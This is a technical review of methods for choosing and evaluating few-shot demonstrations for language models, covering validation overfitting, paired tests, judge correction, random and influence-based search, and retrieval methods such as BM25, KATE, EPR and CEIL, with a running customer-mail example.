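Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much the winning score overstates accuracy. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions repeatedly, four versions at a time, and keep whichever scored best on a fixed selection set. With 16 items in that set, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA, a tool that rewrites instructions automatically, on queries from bank customers. With 16 validation items, its validation scores rose by 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. These results are a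 reason to be wary of tools such as PromptWizard that score candidates on tiny batches.

A larger selection set did not always lead to a better prompt. In Hu and Tang's loops, it raised the real gain on question classification from about 14 points to 24 for the smaller of two models, but made no clear difference on school maths. GEPA's real gains did not grow with the size of the set. A larger set more reliably makes the estimate of the gain less biased, but fresh messages do that too. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused items removed the average bias, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

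The gap can be small when both sets are reasonably large. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) refined prompts on 150 hospital discharge notes and found little difference on another 150. A company that can afford 1,000 labels might sensibly put 200 in the pool, 400 in the validation set and 400 in the final test.

### Comparing two sets on the same messages

Suppose the model gets 80 of 100 validation messages right with set A and 72 with set B. It gets 68 right with both sets, 12 with only A, 4 with only B, and 16 with neither.

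The 84 messages on which they agree provide no evidence about which is better. If the sets were equally good, each of the other 16 would be like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 ≈ 0.077

where the numbers in brackets count the ways for A to win 12, 13, 14, 15 or all 16 of the tosses. Two equal sets would produce such a split about one time in 13. That is encouraging for A but falls short of the conventional threshold of 0.05.

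This paired comparison is much more sensitive than comparing the two totals. Treating 80% and 72% as results from separate samples gives the difference a standard error of 6 points, while pairing gives 3.9. Miller recommends pairing wherever two systems answer the same questions. However, his interval, which relies on the normal approximation, would run from about 0.3 to 15.7 points here, just excluding zero. The exact test is somewhat cautious, so the company should treat the result as borderline and label more messages. If the same proportions held over 200 messages (24 against 8), p would be 0.007. The company would need nearly 800 messages to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of four points between sets that disagree this often.

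The calculation also assumes that the company picked A and B before seeing their scores. If A is the winner among 20 sets, a small p is much weaker evidence. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found that claims about the ranking of six models held up only after accounting for both pairing and the number of comparisons. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a free library that accounts for both, using a table of results for each item. An easier remedy is to choose one candidate on the validation set, then run a single paired comparison against the zero-shot prompt on the final test set.

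### Asking the same question more than once

A model may answer the same message differently on different runs, which adds another kind of noise. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of test messages and one from the model's varying answers. Averaging K answers per message divides only the second part by K. In his worked example, where the model's chance of answering a message correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per message cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds. Ten answers to each of 50 messages therefore give a less precise score than one answer to each of 500 messages.

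Averaging helps most when combined with pairing, because pairing removes much of the noise from the choice of messages. Wang (2025) calculated in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, without either technique, two models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, for the result to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

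Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, is a poor substitute for repeated runs. If it were lowered to zero, the model would always get a message right if it had labeled it correctly 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it had done so 40% of the time. Miller shows that this can increase the noise from the choice of messages or shift the average score. The test should use the same settings as the product. For one-word labels, a developer with access to the model's token probabilities can avoid repeated runs by scoring each message by the probability of the right label.

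### Counting the labels behind a "few-shot" result

A company might report that four demonstrations are enough to sort 91% of its mail. If it used 400 labelled messages to find those four, the result depended on 404 labels. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argued that much early research had overlooked these extra labels. They called using them "tuned" few-shot learning, as opposed to "true" few-shot learning, in which the developer has only the demonstrations.

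They tested nine models, ranging from one with 82 million weights to GPT-3, on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. Each prompt had five demonstrations. To choose among about 12 wordings of the question using only those five examples, they used cross-validation, which hides one example at a time and checks how well the model predicts it from the other four. They also tried a related method in which the model predicts each example from the ones before it.

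Both methods chose wordings that scored 5 to 7 points below the best one, and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For most model sizes, cross-validation had about a 56% chance of beating a random pick. Perez and colleagues seem to have identified the best wording with the same examples they scored it on, so part of the gap is probably due to that wording's luck on those examples. Their main point still holds because methods that barely beat a random pick can't replace held-out labels. A company with only 20 labelled messages would do better to choose a few demonstrations by judgement and keep the rest for a rough test.

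### Scoring open-ended replies

If the model drafts replies to customers, there is no single right answer to compare with. A program can still easily check some requirements, such as whether the reply includes the order number or stays under 80 words. For the rest, people can grade the replies without knowing which demonstration set produced them. Many developers instead use another model, called a judge, to do the grading.

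A judge makes mistakes, so its pass rate differs from the true share of good replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes these mistakes by two numbers, which the developer estimates from a sample that people have also graded. Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails. The standard correction is

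true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, an observed pass rate of 76% corresponds to a true rate of (0.76 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 80%. The judge's errors also shrink differences between sets, so a true gap of ten points appears as seven.

The correction can mislead when the judge's error rate differs between the two sets. For example, one set's demonstrations might lead the model to write long, apologetic replies, and the judge might pass more bad replies of that kind. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one calibration fits every system, and notes that in a near-tie even a modest remaining bias can make the worse system appear better. People should therefore grade a sample of replies from each set. Running the judge again can't replace this grading,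 because *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that a model's repeated judgements of the same item were strongly correlated in every setting it examined.

### Retesting when the model changes

A model update can undo a careful choice of demonstrations, even if it raises the overall score. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study in which Ma and colleagues examined updates to commercial models that detect abusive text. Across the updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy rose, some previously correct predictions became wrong.

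The company should therefore save the answer to every validation message, with the exact model version and settings. After an update, it can rerun the zero-shot prompt, the current demonstration set and one or two runners-up, then read the messages whose results changed. It should do the same when its mail changes, such as after a product launch. *TextReg* (2026) points out that a tuned prompt can still perform well on held-out examples from the original source while getting worse on related but different tasks. Once the company uses the final test set to choose between prompts, that set becomes a second validation set, and the next final test needs newly labelled messages.

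## Choosing one fixed set for every input

A pool of 100 labelled messages contains 75,287,520 sets of five, or about nine billion if order counts. Scoring every unordered set on 400 validation messages would take about 30 billion model calls, which is nearly a year at a thousand calls a second. Any practical method therefore tests a tiny share of the sets, or none, and relies on a rule for finding good ones.

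A company that uses one set for all its mail can read every demonstration and correct any wrong labels. It also sends fewer customer messages to the model's provider than if it chose new demonstrations for each query. The provider can store and reuse the computation for the part of the prompt that doesn't change.

### Random search

Random search has three steps:

1. Draw a number of sets at random from the pool.
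2. Run the prompt with each set on the same validation messages.
3. Keep the set with the highest score.

The number of random sets to try doesn't depend on the size of the pool. With 32 random sets, the chance that at least one is among the best 5% of all sets is 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%, and with 59 it is 95%. Validation noise can still make it hard to identify that set.

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested random search on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*. They compared 32 random sets of three demonstrations. Each demonstration was a validation problem the model had already solved, with the model's own reasoning as the worked solution. On held-out problems, PaLM 2 averaged 60.3% with no demonstrations, 66.9% with one random set and 71.2% with the set that random search found. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 75.1%, 80.0% and 83.3% in the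 same three conditions. On the exam questions of MMLU, where the validation sets were much smaller, the search added only 0.7 points to PaLM 2's score with a random set.

The best sets often used an answer format that suited the task. On puzzles about who is telling the truth, accuracy rose from 55% to 97% with demonstrations that worked out whether each speaker was truthful, one speaker at a time. On a sarcasm task, the best demonstrations gave the answer immediately, and the model did the same despite an instruction to work step by step. A rule such as "choose the longest reasoning" would have helped with the puzzles but failed on the sarcasm task.

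Wan and colleagues also tried a variant called mutation, which uses the same 32 evaluations in four rounds of eight. The first round is random. Each later round tests eight versions of the best set from the round before, each with one demonstration swapped for another. Mutation scored 1.8 points higher than random search on PaLM 2, the same on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 0.8 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

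### One example per cluster

Clustering is a way to choose varied demonstrations without calling the language model. It converts each message in the pool to an embedding and sorts the embeddings into as many groups as the prompt will have demonstrations. The usual algorithm, k-means, assigns each message to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The prompt then gets one message from each group, often the one closest to the centre.

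In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023) compared ways of choosing 16 demonstrations on 24 tasks and 15 models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. Clustering beat random selection fairly consistently on classification tasks, but the two were close on multiple-choice tasks. Picking the examples most similar to each query worked best, but it produces a new prompt every time. With similar examples, the smallest GPT-2 model had a higher average classification score than the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX had with random ones.

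Wan and colleagues found no consistent benefit from clustering. Clustering scored 0.2 points lower than one random set on PaLM 2, 3.3 lower on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 1.5 higher on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Random search beat clustering on all three models, by 1.7 to 8 points. The number of demonstrations may explain part of the disagreement, since three clusters represent a pool much more crudely than 16 do.

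Embeddings also tend to group messages by subject, but the company cares about urgency. A cluster of delivery complaints would contain both the message about the missing wedding parcel and one from a customer who is happy to wait until Friday. Clustering the urgent and non-urgent messages separately would at least guarantee that the chosen set includes some of each.

Some strong results for "diversity" seem to come from methods that choose examples for each query rather than one fixed set. In *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025), Gemma-2 2B scored 84.2 on one dataset with five diverse examples and 68.0 with five random ones. But with only one example, choosing for diversity scored the same as choosing for similarity to the query on all three datasets, so the diversity method probably starts with the example nearest to the query.

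### Examples the model is unsure of

In ordinary machine learning, labelling the cases that a model finds most uncertain is often a good use of a small budget. Margatina and colleagues applied this idea to demonstrations by putting the 16 examples with the highest perplexity in the prompt. Perplexity is higher when the model finds the text less predictable. They rank this method last in their results section, although their introduction describes it as slightly better than random choice. The smaller GPT models did better with the least surprising examples, while the larger GPT-NeoX began to benefit from the most surprising ones, but one model of that size is weak evidence for a trend.

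Low perplexity is also an unreliable guide. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (Nguyen and Wong, 2023) compared seven selection methods across seven models and nine tasks. Choosing the lowest-perplexity (most predictable) examples ranked last on average, just behind random choice.

Perplexity measures how surprising the text is, not how uncertain the answer is. A message full of part numbers and typing errors can have high perplexity but an obvious label, while "No rush at all, but should the charger smell of burning?" is ordinary English that the model may well label wrongly. AdaICL, described earlier, uses the model's confidence in its answer, so the poor results for perplexity are not evidence against it. A company could include borderline messages like the charger question in the pool and then use a search to choose how many to put in the prompt, since a set made up entirely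 of borderline cases would show the model nothing about ordinary mail.

### Estimating the influence of each example

Random search keeps one score and discards the rest. Influence estimates use all of them. The influence of an example is the mean score of the sets that contain it minus the mean score of the sets that don't:

influence(x) = mean score with x − mean score without x

For example, a pool of four messages, A to D, gives six possible sets of two demonstrations. On the validation set, these might score 90% (AB), 66% (AC), 81% (AD), 81% (BC), 84% (BD) and 78% (CD).

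| Message | Mean with it | Mean without it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79 | 81 | −2 |
| B | 85 | 75 | +10 |
| C | 75 | 85 | −10 |
| D | 81 | 79 | +2 |

The best pair is A and B, which scores 90%. The two most influential messages, B and D, score 84% together. A looks slightly harmful because it does so badly with C, and averaging over partners hides how well it works with B. Influence finds examples that work well with most others, which is useful when the pool is far too large to test every combination.

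Nguyen and Wong used pools of 400 examples, with 200 items for validation. They scored enough random sets for each example to appear at least 30 times on average, then built the prompt from the examples with the highest influence. With ten demonstrations per prompt, this takes 1,200 sets and 240,000 model calls. The message task, with four demonstrations per prompt and a pool of 200, would take 1,500 sets.

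Even then, the estimate for a single example is rough. If scores across sets have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of 30 scores has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Nguyen and Wong singled out one mislabelled example as harmful, and its influence was −0.7 points, about the same size as that error.

Their most quoted result is for LLaMA-13B on a science quiz, a gap of 16.3 points between prompts built from the most and least influential fifths of the pool. That was the largest of the 36 gaps they reported, which averaged 2.7 points. Influence had no relation to an example's length, perplexity or similarity to other inputs. The seven models rarely agreed on which examples were best or worst, with at most four in common on any task.

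Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, used nearly the same calculation for a different purpose. They looked for a "stable subset" of 20 examples, out of 1,000, from which almost any random prompt would work well. Their method CondAcc scores an example by the mean accuracy of the prompts that contain it. If p is the share of sets that contain x, then

influence(x) = (mean score with x − mean score of all sets) / (1 − p)

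so the two methods rank examples identically if every example appears equally often. In the small case above, B has an influence of (85 − 80) / 0.5 = 10.

Across five classification tasks and two models, GPT-J and the 13-billion-parameter OPT, prompts drawn from the CondAcc subset scored 7.7 points higher on average than prompts drawn from the whole pool. A second method, Datamodels, gained 6.3 points. It fits a linear equation that predicts the model's answers from which examples are in the prompt and where they appear. The worst prompts also improved. On film reviews, CondAcc raised GPT-J's lowest score among 50 random prompts from 50.8% to 68.2%. The chosen examples were no more varied than random ones, which is further evidence against relying on clustering.

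The strongest baseline in Chang and Jia's tests pooled the examples from the five or ten best random prompts and drew new prompts from that pool. It scored 3 to 5 points below CondAcc. Redrawing breaks up the combinations that had scored well, so this baseline differs from random search, and Chang and Jia did not report how the single best prompt performed. Their method also required a lot of computation. They ran about 50,000 prompts for each combination of model and task, found that the method needed at least 10,000, and used more than 500 GPU hours on the combination that took longest.

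### Choosing the next set to test

Apart from mutation, the methods so far choose which sets to test in advance or at random. A bandit method uses the scores it already has to decide what to test next. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts, who must divide a limited number of pulls between machines that have paid well and machines the gambler has hardly tried. Each machine is called an arm.

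In Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with EASE?*, an arm is an ordered set of five demonstrations. EASE begins by scoring some random sets, then trains a small neural network to predict a set's validation score from the embedding of its text. It samples up to 50,000 new sets, keeps those whose examples most resemble the validation inputs, and tests the one with the highest value of

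predicted score + ν × uncertainty of the prediction

where ν controls how strongly the search favours unfamiliar sets. The new score goes into the network's training data, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

A baseline in *Meta-Sel* (2026) instead treats each single example as an arm and raises or lowers its rating depending on whether the model then answers correctly. Reinforcement-learning methods build a set one example at a time. *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method from 2022, which learns which example to add given the ones already chosen.

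### How CASE works

*Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, June 2025) presents CASE, a method that tries to find good sets with fewer model calls. Each arm in CASE is an unordered set of five demonstrations, one from each of five clusters of the pool. CASE aims to find the ten best arms, and a developer can then use one of them for every query.

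CASE predicts the score of a set by adding up a contribution from each demonstration:

predicted score = Σ αᵢ × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the average similarity between example i and the 20 validation inputs, and αᵢ is a coefficient that CASE learns. Most of the saving comes from using the same coefficient wherever example i appears, because testing one set then also improves the predictions for every other set that shares an example with it.

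CASE keeps a list of the ten sets it currently believes are best and a shortlist of five challengers. Each round goes like this:

1. If the best challenger has a higher predicted score than the weakest of the top ten, the two change places.
2. CASE draws five new random sets and keeps the best five of these and the old challengers, going by predicted score. This costs no model calls.
3. It finds the top-ten set and the challenger whose ranking is most in doubt.
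4. From the 15 sets on the two lists, it picks the one whose result should most reduce that doubt and runs it on the validation set.
5. It refits the coefficients to all the scores so far.

The measure of doubt in step 3 is the gap index:

gap index = challenger's predicted score − top-ten set's predicted score + margin of uncertainty

If the top-ten set has a predicted score of 0.80, the challenger has 0.76, and the margin is 0.09, the gap index is 0.05, meaning the challenger might plausibly be better by that much. CASE stops when the largest gap index falls to 0.1 or less, a tolerance of ten percentage points when accuracy is measured from 0 to 1.

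The formula adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent two demonstrations that work well only together. Since sᵢ never changes, αᵢ × sᵢ amounts to one number per example, much like an influence estimate. CASE would therefore face the same difficulty with messages A, B and C. Its mathematical guarantee also covers only the sets that reach its two lists, not any better sets that it never drew.

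Purohit and colleagues report that CASE makes up to 87% fewer model calls than EXPLORA, an earlier method from the same group. The number fell from 3,619 to 480 on the maths problems of GSM8K, and from 9,986 to 1,420 on a dataset of questions about tables. On AquaRAT, CASE needed slightly more calls than EXPLORA. The 87% is not a reduction relative to random search. If each call answers one validation problem, 480 calls would be enough to score 24 random sets on 20 problems each.

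CASE was about as accurate as EXPLORA. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it scored 79.9% against 77.9% on GSM8K, was up to 1.2 points ahead on three other datasets, and was 1.2 points behind on StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions. Purohit and colleagues chose these demonstrations with the much smaller Mistral-7B and reused them with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cuts the cost further. They did not compare these demonstrations with ones chosen using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nguyen and Wong found little agreement between models, so a company that searches with a cheap model should confirm the result on the one it will use.

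### How much each method adds to random search

A method that makes thousands of calls should be compared with random search that makes the same number. Three of the papers allow this. The table gives average accuracy on held-out items, in per cent:

| Method | Models and tasks | Random search | Method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation (Wan and colleagues) | PaLM 2, hard reasoning | 71.2 | 72.9 | +1.8 |
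| Mutation (Wan and colleagues) | Gemini 1.5 Flash, hard reasoning | 83.3 | 82.4 | −0.8 |
| Influence (Nguyen and Wong) | Seven open models, nine tasks | 57.9 | 58.3 | +0.5 |
| Influence (Wu and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 24 familiar tasks | 76.1 | 74.5 | −1.5 |
| EASE (Wu and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 24 familiar tasks | 76.1 | 77.4 | +1.3 |
| EASE (Wu and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 24 unfamiliar or noisy tests | 31.1 | 40.9 | +9.8 |

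In Nguyen and Wong's experiment, one random set averaged 56.7%, so random search achieved about 70% of the gain that influence did. They shuffled the winning set before the final test, which put random search at a slight disadvantage by removing any benefit from the set's order. Random search ranked ahead of influence on GPT-J and LLaMA-7B.

Influence did worse in Wu and colleagues' comparison, probably because each method could test only 165 sets. With a pool of 100 examples, each example would appear in about eight sets. Testing 165 sets was enough for random search to find a good one, but not enough to estimate every example's influence reliably.

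On the 20 validation items used for the search, EASE was best or tied for best on 17 of 19 tasks, compared with nine for random search. These counts exclude five tasks that every method solved perfectly. On held-out items from all 24 tasks, EASE was best or tied on nine and random search on eight, so much of EASE's apparent lead came from fitting the 20 search items.

The large gain in the last row came from tasks that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not have known. They included an unstated linear formula, a variant of pig Latin, and news and review tasks with switched labels, with up to 90% of the pool deliberately corrupted. EASE won 21 of these 24 tests and random search won one. Wu and colleagues propose that the choice of examples matters less as a model becomes more familiar with a task. When they fine-tuned an open model on three tasks, EASE's lead of 3 to 10 points over random search disappeared.

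The closest comparison for CASE is a version that tests each sampled set once and keeps the best. CASE beat that version by an average of 3.9 points over five datasets, but Purohit and colleagues don't report how many calls that version used. Clustering and perplexity methods don't require scoring sets, so the relevant comparison is a single random draw, which clustering has beaten only sometimes. In the many-shot setting, *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports gains over random choice on nine datasets and describes the best of several random sets as competitive with reinforcement learning.

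The table includes no reasoning models, and its newest model is Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024. Wu and colleagues also left out the instruction when they compared methods, so the ten-point gain may be much smaller for a prompt that states the rule in words. A company's private definition of "urgent" falls between a familiar task and an invented one, and no published result establishes how much a careful search would help with it.

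Random search is the sensible default for the message task. The company could draw 32 random sets of four examples, two from each class, and add one set picked by an experienced colleague. Hand-picked sets beat a random one on only two of the five datasets in Purohit and colleagues' tests, so the company should test this set against the random ones. Scoring all 33 sets on 100 validation messages takes 3,300 calls, and scoring the best eight on the other 300 takes 2,400 more. If the top sets are still clearly better than the rest on these 300 messages, the choice of examples matters for this task, and a longer search with mutation or EASE may be worthwhile.

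## Choosing examples separately for each input

With a fixed set of four demonstrations, most queries will get none on their own subject. Retrieval instead builds a new set for each query from the most similar messages in the pool. For example, the prompt for a missing-parcel complaint contains other parcel complaints.

The usual method is nearest-neighbour search:

1. Run every message in the pool through an embedding model and store the resulting vectors with the labels. This happens once.
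2. When a query comes in, embed it with the same model.
3. Compare the query's vector with all the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
4. Put the most similar messages in the prompt with their labels, followed by the query.

The language model still runs only once per query. With retrieval, a company can also store failure cases such as the burning charger message, which would then appear in the prompt mostly when a related message came in.

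### What retrieval did for GPT-3

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, introduced this method under the name KATE. They began with 100 questions from Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the ten closest examples in the prompt and 31% with the ten farthest. They then ran full tests with two kinds of embedding model, a general one and one trained further on comparing sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

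| Test | Random examples | Nearest, general embeddings | Nearest, sentence-comparison embeddings | Neighbours' answer, no GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 28.6 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 24.0 |
| Web Questions | 41.0 | 47.7 | 50.2 | 23.9 |
| TriviaQA | 59.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 | 26.2 |
| IMDB film reviews | 88.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 50.2 |

The last column shows the scores from copying the nearest example's answer (or, for film reviews, the majority label of the nearest few) without using a language model. On Natural Questions, copying was right 24% of the time, so the prompt already contained the answer to about a quarter of the questions. One test question was about which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan were modelled on, and a retrieved example contained almost the same question with the answer "Persian". Much of the gain on factual questions may therefore come from GPT-3 reading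 the answer in the prompt. That is useful in a product, but it is weak evidence about whether similar examples teach a task better.

The film reviews are a cleaner test because the neighbours' labels predicted the right answer no better than chance. GPT-3 still scored four points higher with those neighbours than with random examples. When Liu and colleagues chose neighbours using embeddings trained on film-review sentiment, GPT-3 reached 93.4%, but a simple vote among the neighbours reached 92.5% without GPT-3. A company with good embeddings should try the vote first, since it costs almost nothing to run.

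The best embedding model varied with the task. Training the embedding model on sentence comparison helped with questions but slightly hurt with reviews, and on TriviaQA the general model did worse than random choice. On Natural Questions, retrieval kept improving as the pool grew from 1,000 examples to 70,000, while the results of random choice hardly changed. A pool of only 200 customer messages may not contain a close match for each input.

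### Searching by shared words

BM25, a standard formula from search engines, needs no embedding model. It scores each pool message by the words it shares with the query:

score = Σ IDF(w) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

The sum runs over the words w in the query, and f is the number of times w appears in the pool message. The constants k and b are often set near 1.5 and 0.75. They limit the credit for repeating a word and reduce the score of long messages, which match more words by chance. IDF gives rare words more weight:

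IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the size of the pool and n is the number of messages that contain w. In a pool of 200, a word like "charger" that appears in three messages has an IDF of 4.05, while "the", if it appears in 160, has 0.23. One shared "charger" therefore counts about 18 times as much as one shared "the".

BM25 matches product names and error codes well, but it can't match "the card reader has died" to "our till won't take payments". Even so, it can beat embeddings. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, tested both on three tasks that turn a sentence into a formal representation, for example by converting a meeting request into a short program. With GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion weights, BM25 scored 26.0%, 52.9% and 46.1%, against 21.6%, 48.7% and 43.6% for embeddings. Random examples scored below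 9% on all three. In tasks like these, particular input words often correspond to particular parts of the output, which probably favours word matching.

### When the nearest examples repeat one another

The two messages nearest to a query are often nearly the same message. Suppose that the query is the parcel that "says delivered" the day before a wedding, and the pool contains these three candidates:

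- A: "Tracking says delivered, no parcel here, and I fly out tonight." (urgent)
- B: "It's marked as delivered but I haven't got it and my flight is tonight." (urgent)
- C: "Ordering for a wedding next spring. When would the parcel come?" (not urgent)

The similarities of A, B and C to the query are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.70. Nearest-neighbour search with two demonstrations picks A and B, although B adds almost nothing to A. C is more informative than B, because it shows that a wedding is not urgent in itself.

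Maximal marginal relevance, a rule from document search, subtracts a penalty for repetition. It picks one example at a time, and each time takes the candidate with the highest value of

λ × similarity to the query − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to any example already chosen

With a weight λ of 0.5, A comes first because there is nothing yet to repeat. If B has a similarity of 0.95 to A, and C has 0.30, the next round gives

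B: 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.035  
C: 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20

so C follows A. B would win only if λ were above about 0.78. The right weight depends on the task, so a developer has to choose it on the validation set.

In image tasks, nearest-neighbour search can pick examples that are nearly identical, but a selector that picks more varied ones does not always do better. In *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations*, Lee, Lin and Diao (2026) had the small model Gemma 3 4B rate pictures. For a blurred photograph, nearest-neighbour search returned only other distorted copies of the same photograph. They trained a selector by rewarding it whenever an added example reduced the model's error, and it learned to pick more varied pictures. With four examples, the average error in guessing a person's age was 6.3 years with this selector and 7.3 with nearest neighbours. For scoring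 attractiveness from 1 to 5, nearest neighbours did better, with an error of 0.39 against 0.62.

Lee and colleagues conclude that variety helps with objective tasks and similarity with subjective ones. The division is doubtful, since one of their "objective" tasks was to predict the crowd's opinion of image quality. The age task is also weak evidence for their conclusion, because the error with no examples was 6.1 years, lower than with four, eight or sixteen examples chosen by any method.

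### Training a retriever on the model's own results

Similarity is only a stand-in for usefulness. Rubin and colleagues measured usefulness directly and trained a retriever, called EPR, to predict it. For each training example, with input x and correct output y, they did the following:

1. They used BM25 to find 50 candidates whose outputs resembled y.
2. They put each candidate in a prompt by itself, followed by x, and had GPT-Neo compute the probability of y.
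3. They marked the five candidates that gave the highest probability as positive and the five that gave the lowest as negative.

The probability of y with no demonstration is the same for all 50 candidates, so this ranks them by how much each one raises the chance of the right answer. The low-ranked candidates make good training material because they look relevant but don't help.

The retriever consists of two small encoders, one for queries and one for candidates. Training adjusts them so that the inner product of the two vectors, written sim(x, e), is high for a positive candidate e⁺ and low for the negatives. It does this by minimising

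loss = −log [ exp(sim(x, e⁺)) / (exp(sim(x, e⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(x, e⁻))) ]

After training, retrieval works as before, with the new encoders in place of general embeddings. EPR scored 31.9%, 64.2% and 54.3% on the three tasks, 3 to 7 points above the best of the other methods. Rubin and colleagues also ranked candidates for each test query by how probable each one made the correct answer, which no real system could know. That ranking scored 43.1%, 71.6% and 73.7%, so EPR missed much of the possible gain.

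Most of the computation goes into preparing the training data. GPT-Neo had to score 2.2 million prompts, one for each of 50 candidates for each of 44,000 training examples. A company with 200 labelled messages has too little data for this method and little reason to try it.

### Scoring the whole set

EPR scores every candidate as if it were the only one in the prompt, so it can still fill a prompt with near-copies. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, built a retriever called CEIL that scores complete sets. It uses a determinantal point process, a probability model in which sets of similar items are unlikely. The score of a set S is

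score(S) = (1/λ) × Σ relevance + log det(L)

where L is the table of similarities between the examples in S, and det(L) is its determinant. For two examples whose vectors have length 1 and whose similarity is s, the determinant is 1 − s². For A and B it is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, and for A and C it is 1 − 0.30² = 0.91. If relevance is similarity to the query, the scores are:

| Set | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
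|---|---|---|
| A and B | 17.8 − 2.33 = 15.47 | 35.6 − 2.33 = 33.27 |
| A and C | 16.0 − 0.09 = 15.91 | 32.0 − 0.09 = 31.91 |

The varied pair scores higher at 0.1, and the repetitive pair scores higher at 0.05. Ye and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and picked one value for each task.

Ye and colleagues trained CEIL much as Rubin and colleagues trained EPR, but on sets of examples. For each training example, they sampled 50 sets of 16, had GPT-Neo compute the probability of the right answer with each set, and adjusted the encoders to give higher scores to sets that made the right answer more probable. To answer a query, CEIL narrows the pool to about 100 near neighbours, then adds examples one at a time, choosing whichever raises the set's score most. They report that CEIL beat both plain and trained retrievers across 12 datasets and helped most when the prompt had room for few examples.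 Training worked much better when they started from EPR's encoders, which requires training EPR first.

### How many queries depend on the choice

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, measured how many queries are sensitive to the choice of examples, which most work on selection leaves out. They ran each test query with 1,000 random demonstration sets, each with one example per class, on Llama 3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Most queries were answered correctly with nearly every set or incorrectly with nearly every set. The share of queries where the choice of examples could easily change the answer ranged from under 1% (film-review sentiment on Llama) to 28% (question types on Llama).

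Their method, DiSP, tries to spend effort only on those queries. A small classifier first predicts how difficult the query is. DiSP then draws random sets of examples, and a second classifier estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly with each one. DiSP uses the first set whose estimate passes a threshold. If none passes within the budget, or if the query looks hopeless from the start, it uses a random set and flags the answer as risky. DiSP flagged 2.2% of queries, and on 88% of those the model failed with almost every random set. A support team could send flagged messages to a person.

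On five classification datasets, DiSP averaged 77.6% accuracy with Llama, compared with 74.8% for BM25, 73.3% for one random set and 66.4% with no demonstrations. With Qwen, the figures were 82.9%, 80.5%, 77.8% and 69.8%, in the same order. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of about 150 queries, so DiSP's lead over BM25 on Llama would be about 21 answers out of 750. DiSP's reported 23-fold speed-up is relative to SeDPO, the slowest trained method in the comparison, while BM25 needs no training.

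DiSP did less well when another group retested it. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, ran it on the same five datasets with four newer small models. It scored 0.2 to 2.4 points below plain nearest-neighbour search with three of the models and 1.2 points above it with the fourth. They limited DiSP to a pool of 20 candidates, which may have lowered its scores, but the result is a reason to start with the simpler method.

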